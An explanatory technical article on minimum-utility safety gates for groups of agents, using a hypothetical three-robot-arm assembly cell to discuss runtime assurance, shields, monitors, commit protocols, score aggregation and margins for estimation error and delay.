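# Safety gates for groups of agents: requiring every agent's utility to clear a threshold before a joint action

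## What is a safety gate for a group of agents?

A safety gate checks an action proposed by an agent (a robot, a vehicle or a program that acts on its own) before the agent carries it out. The gate scores the action and allows it only if the score is high enough. Otherwise the agent carries out a fallback action, such as stopping. A safety gate for a group applies this check to a joint action by several agents. In one form, the minimum-utility gate, the agents may start only if the action scores high enough for every one of them, so the decision depends on the lowest score in the group. The idea applies both to robot arms on a factory floor and to software agents that share a computing cluster.

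### A gate for one agent

Control engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a primary controller that pursues the task, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. A separate mechanism reads the state of the system and the controller's command. If the command is unsafe, the mechanism changes it or switches to a simple backup controller; otherwise it passes the command through. This separation lets engineers verify the small mechanism once and then alter the primary controller without repeating the verification.

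The leading example is the F-16 fighter aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A useful score has to cover more than the present moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues analyze this case for a vehicle whose maximum deceleration is 1 in suitable units. At distance d from the wall and speed v, the vehicle needs v²/2 units of distance to stop, so it can still avoid the wall exactly when 2d − v² is zero or more. That expression can serve as the score, with zero as the threshold. Suppose the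 vehicle is 10 units away at speed 4, and the controller proposes to keep that speed for one more unit of time. The vehicle would then be 6 units away but need 8 to stop, and its score would be 12 − 16, or −4. The gate blocks this action and the vehicle brakes at once, stopping 2 units from the wall.

Designers therefore need to design the fallback as carefully as the score. A ground vehicle can stop and wait in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback may be a circle that it can fly indefinitely. For a spacecraft, the equivalent is a safe orbit.

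A gate can err by releasing an unsafe action or by refusing a safe one. How much a needless refusal matters depends on the setting. One pilot in the Auto GCAS studies thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues regard false alarms as tolerable, since a delayed passenger can nearly always take the stairs.

### Several agents at once

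When several agents act together, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give an example with two agents, blue and orange, on neighbouring squares of a grid, with blue on the left. Each can move left, move right or stay. If orange moves left while blue stays, they collide. If both move left, they remain the same distance apart. Orange takes the same action in both cases, so checking that action alone can't distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one.

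*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about capabilities. Suppose a forbidden capability becomes reachable only when two others are both present. Two agents with one each can then reach it together, even though neither can alone. For example, one software agent might be able to read confidential files and another to send messages outside the company. The paper concludes that an architecture that validates components one at a time and then combines them has no formal guarantee that the whole is safe.

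The counterexample is deliberately minimal and does not show how often real combinations are dangerous. Checking parts can still be useful, but a safety proof must also account for their interactions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method in which each component's guarantee rests on explicit assumptions about its surroundings, and engineers then prove that the other components meet those assumptions.

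Software agents can get in each other's way without physical contact. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams where each user has a separate agent, lists computing clusters and merge queues (where code changes wait to be added to a project) as resources that different people's agents share. These agents may serve users with competing goals, so a good average result for the group can hide a bad result for someone. The study also observes that systems that arise on their own do not always have a team lead available. A gate with a central decision-maker works only if someone has set up that decision-maker.

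### The three-arm cell

In a hypothetical assembly cell, three robot arms, A, B and C, stand around one table. A places a housing in a fixture at the centre, B drives screws into it, and C lifts the finished piece out and sets it on a tray. All three can reach the centre. Each has its own controller and sensors. The arms work in steps and come to rest between them.

A *joint action* consists of one action for each agent, which the group proposes and carries out together. In the cell, A might carry a housing to the centre while B holds position and C sets a piece on the tray. Holding position counts as an action, so a joint action here always has three entries. The *coordinator* collects the agents' scores and decides whether the joint action may start. In the cell, it could be a program on the control computer. *Dispatch* is the release of an approved joint action to the agents, which do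 not start it until then.

The score each arm sends is its *local utility*, which measures how acceptable the joint action is for that arm in the current state. Arm A's score might depend on its clearance from the nearest obstacle, the load on its joints and the firmness of its grip. The score must cover the whole joint action. Carrying a housing to the centre should score high for A if B and C keep clear, and low if B swings in at the same time. If A and B each scored only their own movement, both movements would pass and the arms would collide at the centre. Scoring the arms in pairs would not be enough either. If the air supply can drive any two grippers at full pressure but not all three, every pair would pass even though the three together would fail.

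The *threshold*, θ, is the lowest local utility at which an action may go ahead. The three arms share one threshold, and the minimum-utility gate permits dispatch only if their lowest score is at least θ, so a high score for A cannot make up for a low one for B. When the gate blocks an action, the arms carry out the *fallback action*, which in this cell is to hold position. This is normally safe because the arms are at rest when the coordinator decides. If C were slowly losing its grip on a heavy piece, however, holding position would not be safe, and the designers would need another fallback, such as lowering the piece to the table.

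A *fault* is any departure of an agent, sensor or message from its specified behaviour, whether accidental or deliberate. Examples include an angle sensor on B that reads two degrees off, a lost message, and a tampered controller that always sends a perfect score. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish a fault from a failure, which is a departure in the system's observed behaviour. A fault does not always lead to a failure. For example, B's bad sensor does no harm while B is parked. It becomes dangerous when B calculates its local utility from the wrong position, because the coordinator receives only the resulting number and cannot see how B calculated it.

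The designer must also decide what the gate does when a message is lost. A minimum-utility gate that lacks B's score cannot establish that the lowest score reaches θ, so it refuses the joint action. Auto GCAS has the opposite default. If a subsystem it depends on has failed, it does not start a recovery, and the pilot keeps flying. Each default suits its setting, because a halted arm is usually harmless, whereas a recovery based on bad navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

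### Gate, shield and runtime monitor

A gate acts before a joint action and can only block it. Suppose A and B are both about to enter the centre while C sets a piece on the tray. The scores of A and B fall below θ, so the coordinator does not dispatch the action and all three arms hold position, including C, whose movement would have endangered nobody.

A *shield* also acts before the action takes effect, but it replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. In the cell example, it could let A enter, hold B back and leave C's movement unchanged. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say their shield should change the actions of as few agents as possible. In their grid, it keeps blue where it is and makes orange stay as well. A gate whose fallback is "everyone stays" would have produced the same result there, so a gate and a shield can be hard to tell apart when there are only two agents. That gate would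 also stop a third agent whose action was harmless, whereas a shield could let it act.

Some shields intervene even earlier. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes post-shielding, which overwrites an unsafe choice, from pre-shielding, which gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Both require information about which alternatives are safe, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three options each, two agents have 9 joint actions and ten agents have 59,049. A gate needs scores for only the one proposed joint action, which requires less computation, though the agents still need some model of the consequences to produce those scores.

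A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a running system's events against a written specification. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where a trace is the record of events so far. They recommend at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Suppose the rule is that A and B are never in the centre together. While the arms obey the rule, the verdict is inconclusive, because they may still break it later. Once both arms are in the centre, the verdict is permanently false and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor does not move or stop an arm, so a person or another device has to respond. But it can detect problems after dispatch. If A leaves its approved path halfway through the movement, the monitor can report the deviation, even though the gate has already released the action and can no longer block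 it.

Researchers use these words less strictly. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, applies "monitor" to three techniques: verification, which flags violations; adaptation, which takes remedial action after one occurs; and enforcement, which prevents them. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) lists three ways to enforce a property: suppressing, inserting or replacing events. A gate corresponds roughly to suppression and a shield to replacement.

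Cassar also gives two standards for an enforcer that apply to gates. It should be sound, meaning that it always upholds the specification, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't interfere with a well-behaved system. Both matter because either is trivial to meet alone. A gate can be sound by refusing everything, if the fallback is safe, or transparent by passing everything.

### Where the idea comes from

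The idea of a safety gate comes partly from factory control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement to its process, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Having several computers vote on the output, the usual protection, did not help with upgrades. New software installed on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, and if it is installed on a majority and has a bug, the system fails. The paper proposes the Simplex architecture, which separates safety requirements (staying out of states that cause damage or injury) from performance requirements such as a fast response. Two controllers may then give different outputs, provided that both meet the stated requirements. Later Simplex designs,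 as Hobbs and colleagues describe them, pair an unverified controller with a safety controller and a switch.

Shields have a separate history in computer science, beginning in 2015 as a technique for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings. Researchers soon applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent has to try actions to learn about them, and some of those actions may be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed that a shield can block unsafe actions without access to the internals of the learning algorithm, but somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended the method to groups of learning agents.

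Work on robot teams now also draws on the control tradition. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) discusses runtime assurance and the older theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller restricts what a system may do. According to the paper, these ideas motivate gates but do not specify how a team on a long mission should track its tasks, temporary constraints and locks on shared resources.

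The closest precedent for the three-arm cell is *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, July 2026), which presents a control system for robots and for software agents built on large language models. For a single agent, the system combines "utility-gated dispatch", a fallback that events can trigger, and five "gears" that set how much the agent may do. For several agents, it adds "consensus gating". The test bed is an assembly cell with three UR5 industrial robot arms.

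## How does the minimum-utility check decide?

A short formula expresses the rule of the minimum-utility gate. Let s be the current state, a the proposed joint action, and Uᵢ(s, a) the local utility of agent i. The gate permits dispatch only if

minᵢ Uᵢ(s, a) ≥ θ

The lowest utility is at least θ exactly when every agent's utility is, so the rule gives the same answer as checking each agent separately and joining the results with a logical AND. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) uses this equivalence to combine safety conditions, and also uses the maximum, which corresponds to OR. A gate built on the maximum would allow a joint action if at least one agent's utility reached θ.

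Geometrically, each agent has a set of acceptable joint actions, those it scores at θ or higher, and the gate permits only actions in every agent's set. Suppose A can put the housing down anywhere along a 60 cm line on the table. A accepts positions from 10 to 40 cm, B from 25 to 60 and C from 20 to 50, so all three accept 25 to 40. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) treats set intersection, the minimum and the logical AND as three notations for one operation. Adding an agent can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If C accepted only positions beyond 45 cm, no position would pass.

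In practice, the sets have to describe interactions as well as individual limits. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026), a planner for groups of robots, builds the joint safe set from conditions on each robot (walls, motor limits), conditions on each pair (no collisions) and optional conditions on the whole task. Even pairwise conditions can miss an interaction, as with the grippers' shared air supply. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both, because the two manoeuvres conflict. If the scores leave out an interaction, taking their minimum does not account for it.

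### From proposal to dispatch

In the three-arm cell, one round of the gate could run as follows.

1. *Freeze the state.* The arms hold still, and the coordinator takes one snapshot of their positions, their loads and the pieces on the table.
2. *Propose.* A planning program sends all three arms the same joint action, with an identifying number.
3. *Score.* Each arm calculates its local utility for the whole joint action in the frozen state and returns it with that number.
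4. *Take the minimum.* The coordinator waits for three scores or for a deadline. If a score is missing, it refuses.
5. *Decide.* The coordinator compares the lowest score with θ.
6. *Dispatch or fall back.* If the action passes, the coordinator releases it to all three arms. Otherwise they carry out the fallback action.
7. *Log.* The coordinator records the decision, the lowest score and the arm that sent it.

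Freezing the state ensures that every agent scores the same situation. If A scored the table before C reached across it, and C scored it afterwards, the check would take the minimum of scores for two different situations.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety checks for software agents that use tools, defines a gate in similar terms. Its gate takes the history of actions already carried out, the proposed action and a set of scores between 0 and 1. It then allows, blocks or replaces the action, and it decides before an irreversible action takes effect. The minimum-utility gate can only allow or block. The definition also shows why the log matters, because a blocked action is never carried out and so leaves no trace in the history. Without a log, C's worn gripper could cause twenty refusals in a row, and the record would show only three idle arms.

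### All agents or none

A passed check applies to the joint action as a whole. Suppose B is to leave the centre while A enters it. All three arms score this highly because B will be gone when A arrives, so the plan passes. If the dispatch message then reaches A but not B, A drives into B.

Databases have the same difficulty when one transaction changes records on several computers, such as a transfer between accounts on different machines. The classic solution is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004) describe in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare, and each one that is willing replies "prepared". In the second phase, the coordinator commits the transaction if all of them have replied, and tells them so. If any reply does not arrive in time, the coordinator aborts the transaction. A participant may withdraw until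 it replies "prepared", after which it must wait for the decision.

The gate can use an arm's score as its vote. An arm that returns a score of θ or more must then stay ready until it receives the result. Gray and Lamport count 3N − 1 messages for a successful transaction with N participants, so three arms would need eight messages.

The protocol can stall if the coordinator crashes between the two phases. Suppose it crashes after all three arms have voted yes. Arm A cannot tell whether the coordinator reached a decision, or whether B has already received it. If A abandons the action, B may already be moving and expecting A to move too. If A starts, the coordinator may have cancelled the plan. A therefore has to wait until the coordinator is working again. In the cell, the arms hold position while they wait, so waiting is as safe as the fallback action.

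Gray and Lamport point out that if a replacement coordinator is appointed, a participant may receive orders from two processes that both claim to be in charge. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do. Three coordinators can survive one crash, and ordinary two-phase commit is the case F = 0. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes three-phase commit, which adds a "pre-commit" round before the final decision. If the coordinator crashes before every participant has acknowledged this round, the outcome is always to abort; if it crashes after that, the outcome is always to commit. The guide nevertheless often recommends two-phase commit over three-phase commit, with each participant being a group of redundant machines.

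These protocols ensure that no robot commits while another aborts, but not that all robots learn the decision at the same moment, so A might start a second before B. The dispatch message can include a start time, but if B's copy arrives after that time, A still moves alone. The joint action should therefore tolerate a late partner, for instance by having A check that the centre is empty before entering. Gray and Lamport also assume that a failed process stops and never acts incorrectly, so their guarantee doesn't cover a tampered arm that votes yes and then does something else.

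### Why the lowest score and not the average?

Suppose the planner proposes that A fetch a housing, B collect screws and C lift a finished piece. A returns 0.90 and B returns 0.85, but C has a poor grip and returns 0.20. With the threshold θ set at 0.60, the gate blocks the action because C's score is too low. A gate that used the mean would release it, because A's and B's high scores offset C's low one and bring the mean to 0.65. The action would then go ahead even though A's firm grip on the housing does not stop C from dropping the finished piece.

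Averaging gets worse as the group grows. With nine arms at 0.90 and a tenth at zero, the mean is 0.81.

A designer could protect C by giving it more weight, but this would leave A and B less protected. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, C needs more than 40 percent of the total before the weighted sum falls below 0.60. The weights must add up to 100 percent, so three arms cannot all have that much.

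The table compares the minimum with four alternatives for three sets of scores, with θ = 0.60 throughout. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, and the text below the table explains the smooth minimum.

| Rule | 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65, pass | 0.73, pass | 0.65, pass |
| Geometric mean | 0.53, refuse | 0.65, pass | 0.65, pass |
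| Product | 0.15, refuse | 0.27, refuse | 0.27, refuse |
| Smooth minimum (k = 10) | 0.20, refuse | 0.30, refuse | 0.54, refuse |
| Minimum | 0.20, refuse | 0.30, refuse | 0.65, pass |

The product of scores between 0 and 1 is never higher than the lowest of them, so a product gate refuses every action that the minimum would refuse, and many more. For example, ten arms that each score 0.95 have a product just under the 0.60 threshold. This strictness makes sense if the scores are independent probabilities of success, because the product is then the probability that every arm succeeds. But 0.60 would then be a very low threshold for a single arm, since it allows a 40 percent chance of failure. The geometric mean removes the effect of group size, but it again lets high scores make up for a low one, as the middle column shows.

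The same choice arises in fuzzy logics, where statements can be partly true. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare several of these logics in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. For AND, Gödel logic takes the minimum of the two truth values, and product logic can multiply them. Łukasiewicz logic has a version of AND that adds the two values and subtracts 1, with zero as the floor. Under that rule, two statements that are each 0.80 true combine to 0.60, because their shortfalls add up.

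Some systems replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. The exact minimum has a kink wherever a different agent becomes the lowest, and planning programs that improve an action by following slopes work badly at kinks. The usual approximation for m scores is

−(1/k) ln(e^(−kU₁) + … + e^(−kUₘ))

where k sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, prove that this value never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most ln(m)/k. The lowest score contributes the largest term to the sum. The whole sum is therefore at least that term and at most m times it, and taking logarithms gives the two bounds. The error is greatest when all the scores are equal.

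A gate that uses the smooth version is therefore safe but stricter. With three arms and k = 10, the shortfall can reach 0.11, which is why three scores of 0.65 fail in the table. With k = 2 it can reach 0.55, so even three perfect scores would give only 0.45 and the gate would reject every action. The shortfall also grows logarithmically with the number of agents. A large k brings the kinks back. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) illustrates this for a robot among obstacles. At a setting of 2, the approximation is wrong about whether the robot's position is safe; at 100 it is accurate, but its slope changes less smoothly. A designer can avoid the trade-off by using the smooth version for the planner's search and the exact one for the gate's check of the result, since the gate only compares numbers and doesn't need slopes.

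### The scores that the minimum hides

Engineers also use the minimum in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its quantitative semantics assigns each requirement a number called its robustness, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it does not. The robustness of a simple condition is the margin by which it holds. The robustness of two requirements joined by AND is the lower of their values. If a condition must "always" hold over a period, the requirement's robustness is the condition's lowest value in that period, and if it must "eventually" hold, the highest.

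Suppose A and B must always stay at least 10 cm apart, and C must always grip with at least 20 newtons. Over three readings, the clearance is 14, 12 and 15 cm and the grip is 26, 24 and 27 newtons. The lowest margins are 2 for clearance and 4 for grip, so the combined requirement has robustness 2. Likewise, the requirement that every agent score at least θ has robustness minᵢ(Uᵢ − θ), and the gate permits dispatch when that number is zero or more.

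Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, object that the minimum reflects only the lowest score. A set of ones has robustness 1, and so does a set with one 1 and five tens. This makes learning harder for a program that uses robustness as its reward. If several scores tie for lowest, raising one of them leaves the reward unchanged, so the program gets no sign of progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem.

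They also prove that no AND operator can be sound (zero or more exactly when every part is), idempotent (equal scores combine to that same score) and smooth everywhere. In their proof, if one score is zero and a second is positive, the combined value must be zero, because it changes sign as the first score crosses zero. Raising the second score therefore has no effect while the first stays at zero, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. The value of a smooth operator would then barely change when both scores rise together from zero by a small amount ε. But idempotence requires it to rise by the full ε, which is a contradiction.

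The minimum is not a smooth function. Varnai and Dimarogonas design an alternative that is smooth at most points and rewards partial progress, and Affeldt and colleagues have since given a computer-checked proof that it approaches the minimum as its tuning parameter grows. An older alternative, which combines arithmetic and geometric means, gives the set of ones a value of 1 and the set with five tens a value of about 7.3.

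The objection matters little for the gate's decision itself. The gate uses only the sign of the result, and soundness fixes that sign, so every sound operator applied to the margins above θ gives the same verdict as the minimum. The hidden scores matter more after a refusal. If the scores are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90, one arm needs attention, whereas 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 suggest a bad plan or a problem that affects the whole cell. The coordinator already has all the scores, so it can log every one and not just the lowest.

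In training, a compromise between the mean and the minimum can work well. Jeger, Holt and Puck (2026), in *Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics*, trained twenty simulated robots to survive the cold of a lunar night by sheltering one another. The reward was the mean final temperature of the five coldest robots, which focused training on the robots closest to failure but was less sensitive to a single outlier than the minimum would be. With the energy supply used in training, all twenty robots survived, whereas a motionless huddle lost six.

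The same rule would make a poor gate. If the lowest five of twenty scores were 0.20, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, their mean would be 0.60 and the action would pass, even though one agent scored 0.20. Jeger and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained with too few trials. The number of surviving robots fell to zero while the reward kept improving. They required every robot to survive when they judged the finished policy.

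Other rules lie between "all" and "any". *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) studies conditions that require a set number of several constraints to hold. "Two out of three" is reasonable for three sensors that measure the same thing, since the third is a spare. The same rule would release the action that C scored at 0.20 if it were applied to the three arms.

### When do different agents' scores mean the same thing?

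The robustness of 2 in the earlier example came from comparing a clearance margin of 2 centimetres with a grip margin of 4 newtons. Its sign is meaningful because both margins are positive, but its size depends on the units. If clearance were measured in millimetres, its margin would be 20, and the robustness would be 4, from the grip margin. Local utilities have the same problem, since a score of 0.60 from A, based on clearance, may not describe the same degree of safety as 0.60 from C, based on grip.

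Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has exact results on this question. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, apply them to engineering. They start from a few basic requirements, for example that an outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher. Which rules are then permissible depends on what the designer can compare across agents:

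- If the designer can tell which agent is worse off, but not by how much, the appropriate rule is to judge an outcome by its worst-off agent. This is the minimum.
- If the designer can compare gains and losses but not absolute levels, the rule is a sum, possibly weighted.
- If both levels and differences are comparable, the rule may combine the mean with a penalty for inequality.
- If each agent has its own scale and nothing carries over, no rule meets the requirements and treats the agents equally. With a fixed benchmark outcome, however, the designer can multiply the agents' improvements over that benchmark.

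Irrigation is an example of the last case. Farmers grow different crops on different soils, so a regulator cannot compare what a cubic metre of water is worth to each of them. Shilov and colleagues show that the product rule, with exponents set by the farmers' water rights, gives each farmer a share in proportion to those rights. Many places already divide water this way.

The first case also needs an equity requirement. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Welfarist Control Design* that knowing only who is worse off would also permit a rule based on the median or best-off agent. The equity requirement singles out the worst-off agent by stipulating that moving a benefit from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must never count as a loss.

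These results concern rankings of outcomes, but a gate only needs to check whether each agent's utility meets a threshold, which can differ between agents. With thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the gate permits dispatch if every Uᵢ is at least θᵢ. A could require 5 cm of clearance and C 20 newtons of grip, and nobody would have to say how many newtons are worth a centimetre. If C's designers change its scale and convert its threshold in the same way, every decision stays the same. A common threshold θ is therefore a convention that works if the designers have scaled each agent's score so that θ falls on that agent's own limit of acceptability.

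Careless normalisation can break the convention. One common method divides each score by the range of values it takes across the available options. Hall and colleagues give an example with two agents and three options, in which the first two options tie. Changing only the third option's costs breaks the tie, because it changes the ranges. A gate can fail in the same way. Suppose C's grip can be up to 10 newtons above its minimum, so a margin of 6 newtons scores 0.60 and passes. If the planner adds an option with a margin of 15 newtons, the same 6 newtons score 0.40 and fail, even though C's grip is no worse than before. Fixed physical reference points avoid this, for instance zero at the slipping point and θ at the weakest grip that C's designers accept. Hall and colleagues also prefer measured quantities because agents may misreport their preferences when the outcome depends on the report.

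Scales must be comparable for two other tasks. The first is logging which agent has the lowest utility, since with different units the answer can depend on the choice of unit. The second is picking the joint action with the highest minimum when several pass, which requires knowing which arm is worse off. If the designers cannot tell, they can use the fallback action, holding position, as the benchmark, which Hall and colleagues list among the natural choices in engineering. The coordinator takes each candidate that improves on holding position for every arm, multiplies the three improvements, and picks the candidate with the largest product. Doubling C's scale would double every product and leave the choice unchanged.

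## What does a passed check guarantee each agent?

A minimum-utility gate gives every agent the same guarantee: if the gate permits the joint action a in state s, then Uᵢ(s, a) is at least θ for every agent i. The proof takes one line. The lowest of several numbers is no larger than any of them, so for every agent i

Uᵢ(s, a) ≥ minⱼ Uⱼ(s, a) ≥ θ

The second inequality is simply the condition for dispatch. The proof works for any number of agents and any mixture of scores.

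The guarantee applies to the agents' true utilities in the state where the action starts. In practice, the coordinator compares θ with estimates that the agents calculate from slightly older sensor readings. The utilities also cover only the consequences that their designers included, over the time horizon the designers chose. A passed check can therefore fail to protect an agent in several ways, most of which have a known remedy.

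### Scope: what the score leaves out

Suppose A and B each score only their own movement, based on distance from fixed obstacles, joint load and grip. The planner proposes that A and B enter the centre at once while C holds position. A returns 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.95. The lowest score is far above the threshold of 0.60, so the coordinator dispatches the action, and A and B collide.

The guarantee held because every utility was at least θ. But no utility measured the distance between the arms, so each arm has to score the whole joint action.

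*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh) includes this distinction in its definition of safety. An agent is individually safe if its score reaches a threshold, and a separate set lists the combinations of states that are jointly unsafe. Every agent can reach its threshold while the group is in one of those combinations, for instance when several drones enter a space that is safe for only one. Each agent therefore checks both its own score and the risk of an unsafe combination. Because the agents choose their actions separately, they have to predict one another's actions for the second check. The three arms don't have to make these predictions, since the coordinator sends each of them the whole joint action.

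*Safety is Non-Compositional* reports that in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded software-agent tasks from public benchmarks, some step needed two or more capabilities at the same time. This figure includes harmless steps as well as dangerous ones. The paper proposes pooling the agents' capabilities, adding whatever the pool makes available, and repeating until nothing new appears. The designer can then compare the result with the list of forbidden capabilities.

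A score can cover the whole joint action and still omit a hazard. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports a test of a gate for mobile robots in front of a descending staircase. The obstacle check passed in all 361 decision cycles because the staircase put no object in the robot's path. Only a separate condition on the corridor ahead stopped the robot from driving towards the stairs.

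### Error: scores that are slightly wrong

Let Ûᵢ be agent i's estimate of its utility, and suppose that it is always within δ of the true value. The designer can then restore the guarantee by requiring every estimate to reach θ + δ, because

Uᵢ ≥ Ûᵢ − δ ≥ θ

With θ = 0.60 and δ = 0.05, the gate requires an estimated utility of at least 0.65. Without the margin, an action with a true utility of 0.56 could have an estimate of 0.61 and pass. The margin also blocks some acceptable actions, because a true utility of 0.67 can produce an estimate of 0.62. Only actions with a true utility of at least θ + 2δ, here 0.70, are certain to pass.

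When a score depends on the distance between two agents, both agents' errors affect it. In *Safety-Filtered Distributed Koopman-MPC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate eight warehouse robots that must stay at least 45 cm apart. Each robot subtracts its own largest possible position error and its neighbour's from the measured distance. If both errors can reach 2 cm, the measured distance must be at least 49 cm.

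Larger margins leave less room to move, and eventually there may be no permissible command. Each robot tests for this before it acts. For each available command, it finds the smallest surplus over any constraint, and it then takes the command for which that surplus is largest. If this surplus is negative, the robot cannot meet all its constraints, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim of safety for the next interval. With position errors of up to 2 cm, all 15 runs were free of collisions. At 3 cm the surplus sometimes turned negative, though all five runs still ended without a collision. At 5 cm, one run in five was unsafe.

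Often nobody can name an error bound that always holds. Suppose instead that each agent's bound fails with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one of n bounds fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, nε. All n bounds therefore hold with probability at least 1 − nε. For ten agents and ε = 0.01, that is

1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

This argument, the union bound, does not require the failures to be independent. If they are independent, all ten bounds hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which is only slightly above the 0.90 that the union bound guarantees. If all ten agents rely on one camera and their bounds always fail together, the probability is 0.99. To be 99 percent sure that all ten bounds hold, however the failures are related, the designer needs ε = 0.001 for each agent.

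The same sum applies over time. A hundred joint actions by ten agents involve a thousand bounds, and keeping the total risk to 1 percent requires ε = 0.00001. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies this reasoning to software agents, dividing the risk permitted over a task of H steps by H to set the limit for each step. The paper also shows that the designer can avoid this division by calibrating the gate on whole recorded tasks, provided that future tasks are statistically like the recorded ones.

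If some situations are much more familiar than others, a fixed δ is also larger than necessary in the familiar ones. Zhu and colleagues have each agent learn its score from experience, using a statistical model that returns an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The agent compares the lower end of the likely range with the threshold, so the margin is wide where the agent has little data and narrows as it collects more.

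None of these margins helps against an agent that reports a false score, because its error has no bound.

### Delay: scores that are out of date

A score can be exactly right when an agent calculates it and wrong by the time the action starts. Suppose that a utility changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, that the state moves at a speed of at most v, and that the action starts τ seconds after the measurement. In that time the state moves at most vτ, so the utility falls by at most Lvτ. The gate therefore needs this much extra margin. With estimation error as well, it should permit dispatch only if

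minᵢ Ûᵢ ≥ θ + δ + Lvτ

Suppose each centimetre of clearance adds 0.02 to utility, something in the cell can move at 25 cm per second, and the measurements are 0.2 seconds old. That object may have moved 5 cm since it was measured, so the margin is 0.02 × 25 × 0.2 = 0.10. With θ = 0.60 and δ = 0.05, the gate requires a utility of 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.75. The arms stay still while the coordinator decides, so their speed v is zero. The margin is needed for things that may still be moving, such as a worker's hand or a piece slipping from C's grip.

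The formula must use the longest possible delay, not the average. *LACART* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance, reports position data that were 62.44 milliseconds old on average, and notes that this mean is not a worst-case bound. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 6.24 cm in 62.44 milliseconds, so a margin of 6.24 cm would be too small whenever the data were older than average.

If two agents approach each other, v is the sum of their speeds. Zhang and colleagues' robots can drive at 2.1 metres per second and decide every 0.12 seconds, so two of them can come about 50 cm closer between decisions. That is more than the 45 cm they must keep between them. L is 1 for a distance, because one metre of relative movement changes the distance by at most one metre.

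*Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a margin in simulated swarms of 25 to 100 drones, which share one radio channel and broadcast in turn. A larger swarm takes longer to complete a round, so its drones work with older information. Each drone tries to stay 70 cm from its neighbours, and coming within 30 cm counts as a collision, which leaves a margin of 40 cm. The drones that collided first closed in on each other at 4.0 to 5.1 metres per second, so the margin can absorb a delay of 78 to 100 milliseconds.

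In the main simulations, no drones collided in any swarm when rounds lasted up to 125 milliseconds. That is slightly better than the formula predicts, because the information is on average only half a round old. At 250 milliseconds, 48 percent of the drones collided in a 50-drone swarm and 95 percent in a 100-drone swarm. Error and delay also used up the same margin, as the formula implies. When each measurement error lasted a whole round instead of changing at every control step, a few drones in the 100-drone swarm collided at 75 milliseconds.

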